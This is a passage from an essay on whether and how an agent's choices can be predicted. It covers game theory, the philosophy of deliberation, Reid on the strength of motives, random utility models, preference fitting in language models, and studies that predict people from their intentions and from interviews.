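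Holmes's motives do not quite determine these probabilities. If Moriarty is following the solution, Holmes does equally well at either station, so he has no reason to prefer a 60% chance of Canterbury to getting off there for certain. The advantage of the 60% chance is that Moriarty cannot exploit it even if he finds out about it. A forecaster who assumes only that Holmes will do what is best for himself therefore cannot be sure that even the 60% figure is right.

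The solution does not require objective chance either. Holmes could shuffle three red cards and two black ones and get off at Canterbury if the top card is red. Moriarty would not know the result, but another passenger who saw the card would. If Holmes used a device that depended on quantum events, perhaps nobody could know beforehand. Lewis and Richardson noted that such a device can make a person as unpredictable as the device, but no more so.

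An agent can also become harder to predict by finding more options. Scriven gave the example of an attacker choosing between two cities. A defender who puts every missile around one city has a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. The defender guesses the right city half the time, so the overall chance of stopping the attack is 37.5%. If the attacker considers three more cities, that chance falls to 15%.

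### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

Holmes and Moriarty choose only once, but even opponents who meet repeatedly sometimes can't learn each other's habits, as Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in "On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents" (2001).

Foster and Young's theorem applies to games like matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The players repeat the game indefinitely and can see each other's past moves. Before they start, the payoffs change by small random amounts, and each player knows only his or her own payoffs. Both are perfectly rational, meaning that each uses some rule to predict the other's behaviour from past play and then does whatever is best given that prediction. Foster and Young proved that no choice of rules will let both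 players learn to predict. However long they play, the predicted probabilities will be substantially wrong in some fixed fraction of the rounds.

The reason is easiest to see if the two players of matching pennies, Ann and Ben, each care only about the present round. Ann is indifferent between heads and tails only if she thinks Ben will show heads with one exact probability, such as 0.5137, which depends on her payoffs. Because the payoffs include random amounts, there is practically no chance that her prediction will equal this figure, so she always has a definite best move. If Ben could predict her well, he would expect that move and have a definite best reply. If Ann could also predict Ben well, she would expect his reply and make a different move. Whatever pair of moves they settled on, one player would want to switch after foreseeing the other's move, so they can't both be predicting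 well.

The conditions are quite strict. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players will learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability to what the others will actually do. Foster and Young's players cannot both meet this condition. In 2003 Foster and Young showed that players who are only nearly rational can predict each other well most of the time. Perfect rationality is therefore part of why prediction fails in these games, which is surprising to anyone who thinks forecasts go wrong because people are not rational enough.

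The theorem does not apply to a spectator. One who knew Ann's and Ben's payoffs and the rules they used to make predictions could calculate exactly what each would do before they did it.

### Predicting one's own choice

While the doctor is still deciding, she may find it strange to be asked what she will do. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, imagines a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. A companion asks whether he can tell which way he will go. The hiker says he can't, because he hasn't decided, and that he isn't aware of anything that will cause him to go one way or the other.

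Some philosophers infer that a person who deliberates must believe that nothing has yet determined the choice. If they are right, a determinist contradicts himself whenever he deliberates. According to Baker's *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Kapitan disagrees and holds that the choice only has to be open relative to everything the agent believes at the time. On this view, the hiker can deliberate even if earlier causes have settled which path he will take, as long as he doesn't know which.

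The American philosopher Isaac Levi summed up a related view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz points out in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that philosophers have used it to make two claims. The modest one is that people cannot be certain which option they will choose while they are still deciding. The bold one, which Levi and the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended, is that they cannot assign any probabilities to their options at all. On this view, the doctor's brother can think there is a 63% chance that she will move, but she can't think so herself while she is deciding.

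Spohn's argument is about inferring beliefs from bets. If someone thinks £10 is exactly the right price for a bet that pays £15 if it rains, we can infer that she thinks the chance of rain is two-thirds. Suppose the doctor would rather stay, but would move for a profit of more than £4. She will take a bet that costs £10 and pays £15 if she moves, because she can then move and make £5, but she will refuse one that costs £4 and pays £6, because a £2 profit is not enough. Both bets offer the same odds, so her answers depend only on the profit, and we can't infer from them how likely she thought she was to move.

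Rabinowicz replies that this argument assumes the doctor is certain that she will move if she takes the £10 bet, which even the modest claim rules out. He considers a version that avoids this problem, but objects that it would also stop her from assigning probabilities to what she will choose next year, even though Levi himself thought that we can predict our own later choices.

Rabinowicz concludes that offering someone a bet can change the belief it is supposed to measure, much as a cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea. This is a reason not to define probabilities by bets, but it doesn't follow that the doctor has no probabilities. He describes a way to measure them, in which she agrees to a price at which she will either buy or sell the bet, whichever the other person later demands. If she has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives her no extra reason to move or to stay.

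Levi instead started from the premise that an action isn't an option for someone who is certain she will not do it. He argued that if the doctor could bet on her own choice, she would accept any odds on the best option, since she could take the bet and choose that option at the same time. She would therefore have to give the best option a probability of 1 and every other option a probability of 0. The worse options would then not be options, and it would make no sense to advise her against them. To avoid this result, Levi denied that she could have probabilities for her own choice.

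Rabinowicz answers that someone who is willing to do two things together may not be willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow lorry may be willing to pull out and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he isn't sure that he will pull out. Similarly, the doctor may be willing to bet on moving and then move, but unwilling to bet if she has any doubt that she will move.

These probabilities can be of some use, although Spohn also argued that they would be useless because people simply choose what they like most. If the doctor knows that she is very unlikely to join a circus, she need not spend an evening thinking about it. Such probabilities may also explain why some people cannot settle on a decision. In a story that philosophers often discuss, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow, and wonders whether to flee to Aleppo. Death relies on a very good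 forecast of where the man will be. The more the man inclines towards either city, the more likely it becomes that Death will be waiting there, so the other city looks safer.

The philosopher Alan Hájek also rejects the bold claim. In "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016), he argues that people can rationally give probabilities to their options while choosing between them. He and Rabinowicz seem to be right. If the doctor has turned down every job outside her home town for 20 years, she has good evidence about what she will do this time, and she still has it while she thinks about the new offer.

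The modest claim is harder to reject. Baker accepts that the doctor can be certain what she will do if her certainty comes from deliberating. But he asks what the point of deliberating would be if a brain scan had already made her certain that she will move. He admits that this intuition supports the claim only provisionally. His opponents think the intuition comes from fatalism, since someone can be certain that she will do something and still have the power to do something else.

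In *Prediction and Decision*, a paper for the Aristotelian Society in London, Hieronymi (2026) replies that "Will I do it?" and "Shall I do it?" are different questions, which we need different reasons to answer. Evidence that I will go for a walk answers the first, but I won't go for a walk intentionally until I have answered the second. In one of her examples, a friend who knows me extremely well tells me that I will adopt a child. I trust my friend and become certain that I will. But I have not yet decided to, because I don't yet see the reasons in the way my friend expects me to. Deliberating still has a point, since I will adopt the child only if I decide to.

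Hieronymi thinks that people confuse being certain about an outcome with believing that their decisions cannot affect it. Someone with a 30% risk of a genetic disease that no treatment can prevent is uncertain whether she will get it, but has nothing to decide. In the adoption case, I am certain of the outcome, yet it still depends on my decision. Seriously considering the reasons against adopting may make most people slightly less certain, but that gives us no reason to think that staying certain would be irrational.

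Predicting one's own choices is more problematic when one expects to do something one thinks one should not. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler describe someone who is thinking of running a marathon. She has an 80% chance of getting a place in a lottery and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would multiply the two figures and put the chance that she runs at 64%. Marušić and Schwenkler think she should not treat the figures alike, because getting a place is a matter of luck but running is up to her. In their view, she should take the second figure as a sign that running a marathon is difficult, and train harder or join a gym. If she used it to predict herself, she would have to say, "I will run, though there is a 20% chance that I won't."

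Hieronymi thinks the same evidence can serve both purposes. Someone who nearly always puts off writing reviews should take this into account when an editor asks for one and may do better to decline. The runner could likewise train hard and still avoid paying for a hotel room she can't cancel. And if reading that one runner in five drops out leads her to hire a trainer, her chance of running may rise above 80%, so the bookmaker will have to change the odds.

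### Forecasters whom the agent cannot hear

Most of these difficulties would disappear if the forecaster kept the forecast private. For example, the official who wants to know how many people will go to the coast needs to allow for their reaction to the forecast only if they hear it. And even if Levi was right that the doctor cannot predict her own choice, that would not stop her brother from predicting it.

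A forecaster who keeps the forecast from the agent still has to know the relevant facts, and can give only probabilities if the choice involves objective chance. The forecaster must also finish calculating before the agent acts, which may be impossible if the agent is much better at calculating, as an advanced AI system might be. These limits apply to every forecaster except perhaps Clarke's God.

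Scriven pointed out that a contrarian can prove wrong only one fewer forecaster than there are options. If the doctor's brother secretly predicts that she will move and her sister secretly predicts that she will stay, one of them will be right. But that doesn't help someone who has to decide beforehand which of them to believe.

It is also difficult to use a forecast without revealing it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks at a man's driving record and immediately refuses to cover him. The agent says nothing about the future, but the man can tell that the agent expects him to have another serious accident. He may then drive more carefully and never have one. Scriven advised a forecaster with secret knowledge of an opponent to wait to use it until there is a great deal to gain, because the opponent will probably notice the first time the forecaster acts on it.

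## Whether the strength of a motive can be measured before the choice

Predicting an agent's choice usually requires knowing how strong its motives are. Reid doubted that anyone could know this before the choice. When his opponents said that the strongest motive always wins, he asked how they knew which motive was the strongest. If they call a motive the strongest because it won, they are saying only that the winning motive wins, which is true of every choice and so doesn't help predict one. Otherwise, they need a way to measure strength that doesn't depend on which motive wins.

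He agreed that the strength of motives can be compared when they are of the same kind. A bribe of a thousand pounds is plainly a stronger motive than a bribe of a hundred. But he saw no rule for comparing money with fame, or duty with ambition. The doctor's choice between better pay and living near her parent also involves motives of different kinds.

### Reid's two tests

Reid suggested two tests of a motive's strength. The first applies to what he called animal motives, which are appetites and passions such as hunger. The stronger of two animal motives is the one that we feel takes more self-control to resist. The second applies to rational motives, which require judgment. The strongest of these is the one we judge we should follow for the sake of our duty and our real happiness.

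These tests can give opposite results. Suppose someone offers a cigarette to a smoker who has decided to quit. Refusing it takes great effort and accepting it takes none, so his craving is stronger than his concern for his health by the test of effort, but weaker by the test of reason. Reid thought that when people act wisely, the winning motive is the strongest by the test of reason but commonly the weakest by the test of effort, and that the reverse is commonly true when they act foolishly. He concluded that, by either test, the strongest motive does not always win, although he believed that in animals the strongest appetite always does.

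Both tests can be applied before the choice, but neither is much use to a forecaster. The first relies on how hard the smoker finds it to refuse, which only he can feel. The most reasonable choice is the same for every smoker in his position, so the second test cannot distinguish those who will quit from those who won't. When the tests conflict, the forecaster also needs to know how much self-control the smoker has. The forecaster wants a measure of how much each motive influences this person's choices. Davidson, too, distinguished this influence from how good the person thinks each reason is.

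Reid also considered that his opponents might define a motive's strength as whatever causes it to win, and infer that strength from the result, just as we infer that the heavier weight is on the side of the scales that goes down. He answered that this assumes motives cause our actions, which is the point in dispute. This is a fair reply to someone trying to prove necessity, but it overlooks that past weighings can predict new ones. A shopkeeper who has seen a brass weight outweigh a bag of flour, and the flour outweigh a bag of sugar, can predict that the brass weight will outweigh the sugar. That prediction could be wrong, so "heavier" must mean more than "went down last time". Psychologists and economists have similarly tried to measure the strength of motives by estimating it from some choices and using the estimates to predict others.

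### Random utility models

People compare things less consistently than scales do. In the 1920s the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone showed people pairs of stimuli, such as two lights, and asked which was brighter. As Moscati explains in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, the same person comparing the same two lights would sometimes give different answers. Thurstone counted one light as brighter if the person picked it more than half the time. He also used the inconsistencies to estimate how different in brightness two lights seemed, since people contradict themselves more often about lights that look nearly the same.

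A random utility model, which splits each option's value into a fixed part, *V*, and a random part, applies this idea to choices. The random part varies from one occasion to the next, and the person chooses whichever option has the higher total at the time. The doctor therefore moves if

*V*(move) + random part > *V*(stay) + random part.

The chance that she moves depends on the difference between the fixed parts and on how the random parts vary. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, noted that the two best-developed models of the time differed only in this second respect. Thurstone's used the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The other, which the American psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959, used the very similar logistic distribution, which gives a simpler formula:

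chance of moving = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/*s*)).

Here the gap is *V*(move) − *V*(stay), and *s* is the scale of the noise, or how widely the random parts vary. If the doctor gives pay and nearness equal weight (*w* = 0.5), moving is worth 3 and staying is worth 2, so the gap is 1. If *s* = 1, the chance that she moves is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73.

In the formula, the probability depends only on the gap divided by the noise scale. A doctor with a gap of 2 and a noise scale of 2 also has a 0.73 chance of moving, so nobody could tell the two doctors apart by watching them make this choice, however often they made it.

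| Gap between the fixed values | Scale of the noise | Chance that she moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

This matters if her behaviour changes. If the chance that she moves rises from 0.73 to 0.88, she may have come to care more about pay, or she may want exactly what she wanted before and be making fewer mistakes.

The forecaster can learn more by varying the offer. If the new post paid 4 instead of 6, moving and staying would both be worth 2 to her, and she would be equally likely to do either, whatever the scale of the noise. If *a* is the level of pay at which she moves half the time, then *wa* = 4(1 − *w*), so *w* = 4/(*a* + 4), which gives 0.5 when *a* is 4. This break-even pay would fall if she came to care more about pay, but would stay the same if she only became less erratic. The forecaster can therefore infer from her choices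 how strong one motive is compared with another, but not whether both motives are twice as strong and the noise is twice as large.

The American economist Daniel McFadden developed these models further in the 1970s. He showed what the random parts must be like for Luce's formula to hold, and he made the fixed part depend on features that researchers can measure, such as the cost and length of a journey in money and time. Researchers can therefore use the models to predict choices that include options nobody has had yet. Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco area, McFadden and his colleagues studied how commuters chose between cars and buses, and used the results to forecast that 6.3% would take the train. The actual share was 6.2%, while the official forecast had been 15%. McFadden admitted that they were lucky to come so close. It is also easier to predict the share of commuters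 who will take the train than to predict what a particular commuter will do.

Assumptions about the noise can greatly change the predicted probabilities. Suppose a second hospital in the new city offers the doctor an identical post. With three options, Luce's model makes the chance of each proportional to e^*V* (when the scale is 1), so the chance that she moves to one hospital or the other rises from 0.73 to 0.84. This is hard to believe, because the second post gives her no new reason to leave home. The mistake comes from assuming that the random parts are independent. If she wakes up keen on the new city, both posts will look better to her.

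### Mosteller and Nogee's bets

Very few people receive enough job offers for anyone to find their break-even point, so it is easier to offer them many small bets. The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee did this with real money at Harvard in 1949 and reported the results in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). Thurstone had once tried to measure how strongly someone wanted various goods by asking about imaginary choices, and the economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis had objected that only real choices would do.

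In the procedure Moscati describes, ten Harvard students and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard each received a dollar at the start of every session. The experimenters showed them a hand of poker dice, such as 66431, told them the odds of beating it, and named a prize. The participants could refuse the bet or roll five dice. If they beat the hand, they won the prize, which ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07. Otherwise they lost 5 cents.

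For each hand, the experimenters varied the prize until they found the amount at which the person accepted the bet half the time. They then assumed that the person maximised expected utility, and set the utility of losing 5 cents at −1 and the utility of refusing at 0. If *p* is the chance of winning, a person who is indifferent must satisfy

*p* × utility of the prize − (1 − *p*) = 0,

so the prize has a utility of (1 − *p*)/*p*. With a one in six chance of winning, this is 5. Someone who valued every cent equally would be indifferent when the prize was 25 cents. If a cautious student held out for 35 cents, then 35 cents was worth only five times as much to him as 5 cents. Repeating this with seven hands gave seven points on each person's utility curve. The students tended to be cautious and the Guardsmen tended to like risk. One student was so erratic that the experimenters could not find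 a curve for him at all.

The experimenters then used the curves to predict whether each person would accept more complicated bets, with two hands and two prizes. They judged these predictions "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". This modest success is the kind of evidence needed to answer Reid's dilemma, because they had measured how much each person wanted various sums before he saw the new bets, and his choices could have shown their predictions to be wrong.

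Their measurements depended on another assumption, that people believed the odds they were told. Experiments in the same period suggested that gamblers overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. If a student treated a one in six chance as one in five, he would be indifferent when the prize had a utility of 4, but the experimenters would record it as 5. Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's students, pointed out that this was a serious problem for the whole method. When both the utility and the believed probability are unknown, there is one equation and two unknowns. (Davidson, Suppes and Siegel designed their own experiment to get round this.)

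### Tversky's intransitive choices

All these methods assume that each option has a value of its own. If so, preferences must be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. In 1955, Davidson and Suppes asked seven music students to choose between bets whose prizes were classical records. According to Moscati, the students made so many intransitive choices that it was difficult even to rank the records, probably because the records seemed too alike.

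Tversky set out to produce intransitive choices with five gambles. Gamble *a* paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before, but its probability of winning was 1/24 higher, so gamble *e* paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Tversky printed the prizes as figures but showed the probabilities only as the black part of a disc. He expected some people to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference between *a* and *e* and choose *e*.

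He tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. Each of the eight compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. One student preferred *a* to *b* 75% of the time, *b* to *c* 85%, *c* to *d* 80% and *d* to *e* 85%, yet preferred *e* to *a* 85% of the time. If a gamble's value decides how often someone chooses it, *a* must be worth more than *b*, and so on down to *e*, but *e* must also be worth more than *a*, and no set of numbers can satisfy all of these conditions. Six of the eight students made intransitive choices like this, and the result was statistically significant for five of them.

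Tversky found the same pattern when he asked 36 students to choose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skills. He selected 15 of the students for further testing. About 31% of their choices among sets of three applicants were circular, compared with the 20% he would have expected from people with transitive preferences who sometimes chose inconsistently. None had noticed that their choices were circular. One student who saw his results said he must have made a mistake, but he thought the rule he seemed to have followed was reasonable once Tversky explained it.

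Tversky selected people who were likely to behave like this, so his figures do not show how common the behavior is. He said he was asking only whether reliable intransitivity could occur. The pattern also seems to depend on the options. When he made the differences in probability larger, 6 of 36 new students showed it in a short test, compared with 13 for the original gambles.

Later researchers have questioned whether even these students had intransitive preferences. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor report that early replications supported Tversky but more recent work cast doubt on the evidence. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined his data along with other studies and argued that nobody yet had unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences.

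One difficulty is that people can change their minds between sessions. Suppose someone ranks three gambles *x*, *y*, *z* in the first week, *y*, *z*, *x* in the second, and *z*, *x*, *y* in the third. Her preferences are transitive every week, but over the three weeks she prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x* two-thirds of the time each. With five gambles, any single ranking can agree with at most four of the five preferences in a cycle, so the five proportions can add up to at most 4 for someone who switches between rankings. The proportions for Tversky's student add up to 4.10, but with only 20 comparisons of each pair, chance could easily account for the small excess.

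Either explanation makes a motive's strength hard to measure. If Tversky was right, how much the prize counts depends on which other gamble it is compared with. If the student's ranking changed from week to week, a measurement from one week may be wrong the next. But intransitive choices can still be predictable. Anyone who knew the student's rule, "go by the prize unless the chances look very different", could have predicted most of his choices without giving any gamble a fixed value.

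### Separating what people want from how they choose

So far, the forecaster has had to make assumptions about how noisy people's choices are, what they believe and how they compare options. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the forecaster cannot avoid such assumptions by learning all this from behaviour as well, even when they know exactly what someone would do in every situation.

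Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into two parts. The *reward function* gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent wants it. The *planner* is the procedure that turns these wants into actions, and it includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the agent's behaviour and has to work out both parts from it. They point out that any reward function will fit the behaviour if it is combined with a suitable planner.

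For example, the doctor moves, and someone suggests three explanations:

- She wants the better pay more than she wants to be near her parent, and she is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to be near her parent more than she wants the pay, and she always does the opposite of what would satisfy her.
- She wants nothing, and simply follows a fixed list of instructions, one of which is to accept this job.

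The second and third explanations sound absurd, but they fit everything she does as well as the first. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, gives us little reason to choose the first over the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs, one to the reward function and one to the planner.

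The third explanation, that the doctor wants nothing, may be even simpler. Any explanation of her behaviour must contain enough information to work out what she does, and adding that she wants nothing takes only a few more lines of program. A sensible explanation must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, thinking about digits from their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to specify the size of the effect for each product.

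The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that sensible explanations are always more complicated. It supports this by noting that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating wants from mistakes. Its other results hold only for what it calls reasonable programming languages, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was very short.

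The argument weakens forecasting less than it may seem to. The observer in it already knows what the doctor would do in every situation, so all three explanations lead to the same forecasts. The forecasts differ only if her planner changes. If a friend teaches her to stop acting against her own wishes, then on the second explanation she will now stay with her parent. On the first, she never had that habit, so her choice will not change. Real forecasters also have to extrapolate from the few choices they have seen, and the wants they attribute to someone affect how they do it.

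People often agree about each other's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Davidson's principle that we have to find people largely rational is one such assumption. It rules out the idea that the doctor always defeats her own purposes, but it doesn't settle whether she turned down an earlier job because she cared little about money or because she forgot to post the form.

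### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have recently applied random utility models to large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. These can answer thousands of questions without getting bored or remembering their earlier answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They asked each question with the options in both orders and fitted a version of Thurstone's model to the answers. Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

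Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. As in the doctor's case, the probability depends on the gap divided by the noise.

The larger models gave highly consistent answers. Their preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, and the fitted utilities also predicted comparisons that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is much better than guessing, but the models still passed over the "strongest" option in more than a third of cases, even though they only had to name it.

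A model can say what it would prefer without having to act on it, and Friedman and Wallis would have made the same objection here as they did to Thurstone. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore required 20 models to start work on whichever task they chose. The more capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences. They tended to choose the shorter version of tedious tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, more often than the shorter version of creative ones. Several models also strongly favoured an option because of where it appeared on the page, much as the shoppers favoured the stockings on the right. The researchers had to estimate and remove this effect before they could measure how much a model preferred one task to another.

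Even very consistent preferences may not affect other kinds of behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94%. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for something the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving the lives of a particular group of people. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

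If a high utility were a strong motive in the ordinary sense, the models should have written better when more was at stake. The judges preferred the entries written for the high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. With an added instruction to make a real effort, the models produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time, so they were capable of writing better. Some outcomes did affect their writing. When winning would pay for something plainly harmful, their entries beat those written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

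Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent preferences between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model to do anything else. This seems right, although a conscientious person might also write equally good essays for a charity she loves and one she finds dull. Zhou and Ackerman also report that in Slama and colleagues (2026), models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but had little consistent effect on how well they performed tasks.

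Some of the failures may come from assuming that a model makes no mistakes. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models seemed more concerned about others and the environment when asked about their preferences than when playing games, where they favoured their own payoffs. The researchers had more success when they estimated a model's preferences and the precision of its decisions (the reverse of noise) together from its play in one game, then used both to predict its choices in another. These predictions were generally at least as accurate as assuming that the model would play almost perfectly for the goals it had been given. The result supports measuring a motive's strength and the noise together, from behaviour similar to the behaviour being predicted.

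Researchers can also look inside a language model, which may be the closest anyone has come to the independent measure Reid asked for. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, a simple formula that estimates a task's utility from the numbers inside a model as it finishes reading the task. The researchers fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks and tested it on others. They report that it predicts which tasks the model will prefer, and that pushing the internal numbers in the direction the probe detects changes the model's choices. Because the probe reads one task at a time, it estimates that task's utility before the model has compared the task with anything. But the researchers needed earlier choices to find out which internal numbers mattered, just as the maker of the first thermometer had to check it against things already known to be hot or cold.

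### How far this answers Reid

Reid's opponents could now define a strong motive as one that has tended to outweigh others in past choices, by an amount that also predicts how it will do against new ones. This definition has content because its predictions can fail, as they did when Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote no better for the outcomes they had ranked highest.

But those who say that the strongest motive always wins would have to give up the word "always". In a random utility model, an option's total value is the sum of a fixed part, which a forecaster can estimate in advance, and a random part, which the forecaster cannot find out until the person has chosen. The option with the higher total always wins, but the option with the higher fixed value only usually does. The claim that the strongest motive always wins is therefore false if strength means the fixed value, and if it means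 the total, it is the empty claim that Reid objected to.

The measurements also do not settle Reid's main disagreement with his opponents. He thought of motives as advice, so he could accept every published utility curve as a record of how often people have followed a certain kind of advice.

A forecaster who uses such a record has to assume that the motive will count for as much in the new choice as it did in the old ones, and that the noise will be about the same. The forecaster can check this for small bets on dice by offering more bets, but checking it for the doctor is much harder. The forecaster might estimate how much she cares about money from the weekend shifts she has accepted or refused, but a shift takes up one Saturday she could spend with her parent, and the new job would take up nearly all of them.

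## How much uncertainty remains when a person is well known

Nobody has tested whether errors in predicting how doctors respond to job offers shrink towards zero as forecasters learn more about them. But researchers have measured how well they can predict people from stated intentions, long interviews, earlier choices and brain scans. Some of these studies concern choices people had reasons for. Others concern survey answers, or which of two buttons people press when it makes no difference, and we can learn less from these about the doctor.

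### What people say they intend

The simplest way to find out what people will do is to ask them. *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002), by the psychologist Paschal Sheeran, combined ten earlier reviews covering 422 studies of how well this works. In a typical study, researchers ask people how strongly they intend to do something, such as exercise, and later check whether they did it. The average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

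A correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour means that, by the usual measure (the correlation squared), differences in intention account for 28% of the differences in behaviour. Suppose half the participants in a study intend to exercise, and half of all participants do. At that correlation, a forecaster who predicts that everyone will do as they intend is right just over three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for someone who guesses. Some other reviews have found that intentions account for closer to a fifth of the differences, which would lower the forecaster's accuracy to about 72%.

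Part of this success may have little to do with intentions. People who intend to exercise are also more likely to live near a gym or to have exercised for years. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Sheeran therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group and compared its later behaviour with that of a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 of a standard deviation, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but did more of the intended behaviour than about 64%.

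Sheeran and Webb (2016) warn in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that how well a factor predicts behaviour does not tell us how much behaviour will change if we alter that factor. This matters to a forecaster when an intention is new. If the doctor's brother has just talked her into wanting to move, he should be less confident that she will go than if she had wanted to for years.

These studies predict behaviour from intentions, which is slightly different from predicting it from motives. Someone who intends to run on Saturday has already weighed the reasons and made at least a provisional choice, but she may wake up with a cold, forget, or decide to stay in bed. Sheeran and Webb also point out that most behaviour is habitual or an automatic response to the situation. The forecaster usually knows only how strongly each person said they intended to act, so even Hume would expect many mistakes.

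### Simulations built from interviews

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected much more information about each person. They recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population in age, race, region, education and political views. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life, family and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model the whole transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and instructed it to answer questions as that person would.

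The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about their background, behaviour and beliefs. The simulations gave the same answer as the real person 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. The participants retook the survey two weeks later and repeated their own answers 81% of the time. Park and colleagues divided 69% by 81% and reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that 85% is not the share of answers the simulations got right. It adds that the study used only questionnaires and set tasks, and did not test whether someone who knew the participants well would find the simulations convincing.

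In a revised version of the paper, Park and colleagues used a newer language model and compared several kinds of information. They also trained a smaller model further on the participants' responses.

| Information about each person | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts, such as age, race and political views | 60% |
| The interview | 69% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 73% |
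| Both of these, with further training on participants' responses | 75% |
| For comparison: the person's own answers two weeks later | 80% |

Errors fell from 40% to 25%, as Hume and Mill would have expected. But many of the answers were not choices. Park and colleagues estimate that people had directly stated the answers to about one in ten questions during the interview, and had said enough for the model to infer the answers to another four in ten. If a man says he is a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that he probably has no supervisor at work, but this isn't a prediction of what he will decide.

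The participants also played five economic games for real money, which are closer to the kind of choice this account is about. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulations based only on demographic facts missed the person's actual choice by an average of 0.27, and those based on interviews and surveys missed it by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. Using interviews and surveys instead of demographic facts therefore did not improve the predictions, although there was room for improvement, since people's own choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21. The model with further training reduced the error to 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

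One reason was that the simulations chose too much like people trying to earn as much as possible. A forecaster who assumes too much rationality makes the same mistake, and here knowing more about the person did not correct it. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without revealing how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. For example, a forecaster may hear someone speak sincerely about generosity for two hours and still not know how much of $10 she will give to a stranger.

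### Why people's own consistency is not a limit

The participants' consistency is not necessarily the limit on how well a forecaster could do. Even if people contradict their own earlier answers 20% of the time, a forecaster might be able to predict more than 80% of their later answers, and the contradictions may not be due to chance.

People may answer the same question differently the second time because they misread it, click the wrong box, or change their minds after watching the news. Park and colleagues use participants' consistency across two surveys, taken two weeks apart, as a benchmark for "aleatory uncertainty", meaning uncertainty due to chance, but they include measurement error and gradual change among its causes. A forecaster who knew that someone had watched a documentary about prisons between the surveys could have predicted her new answer about sentencing.

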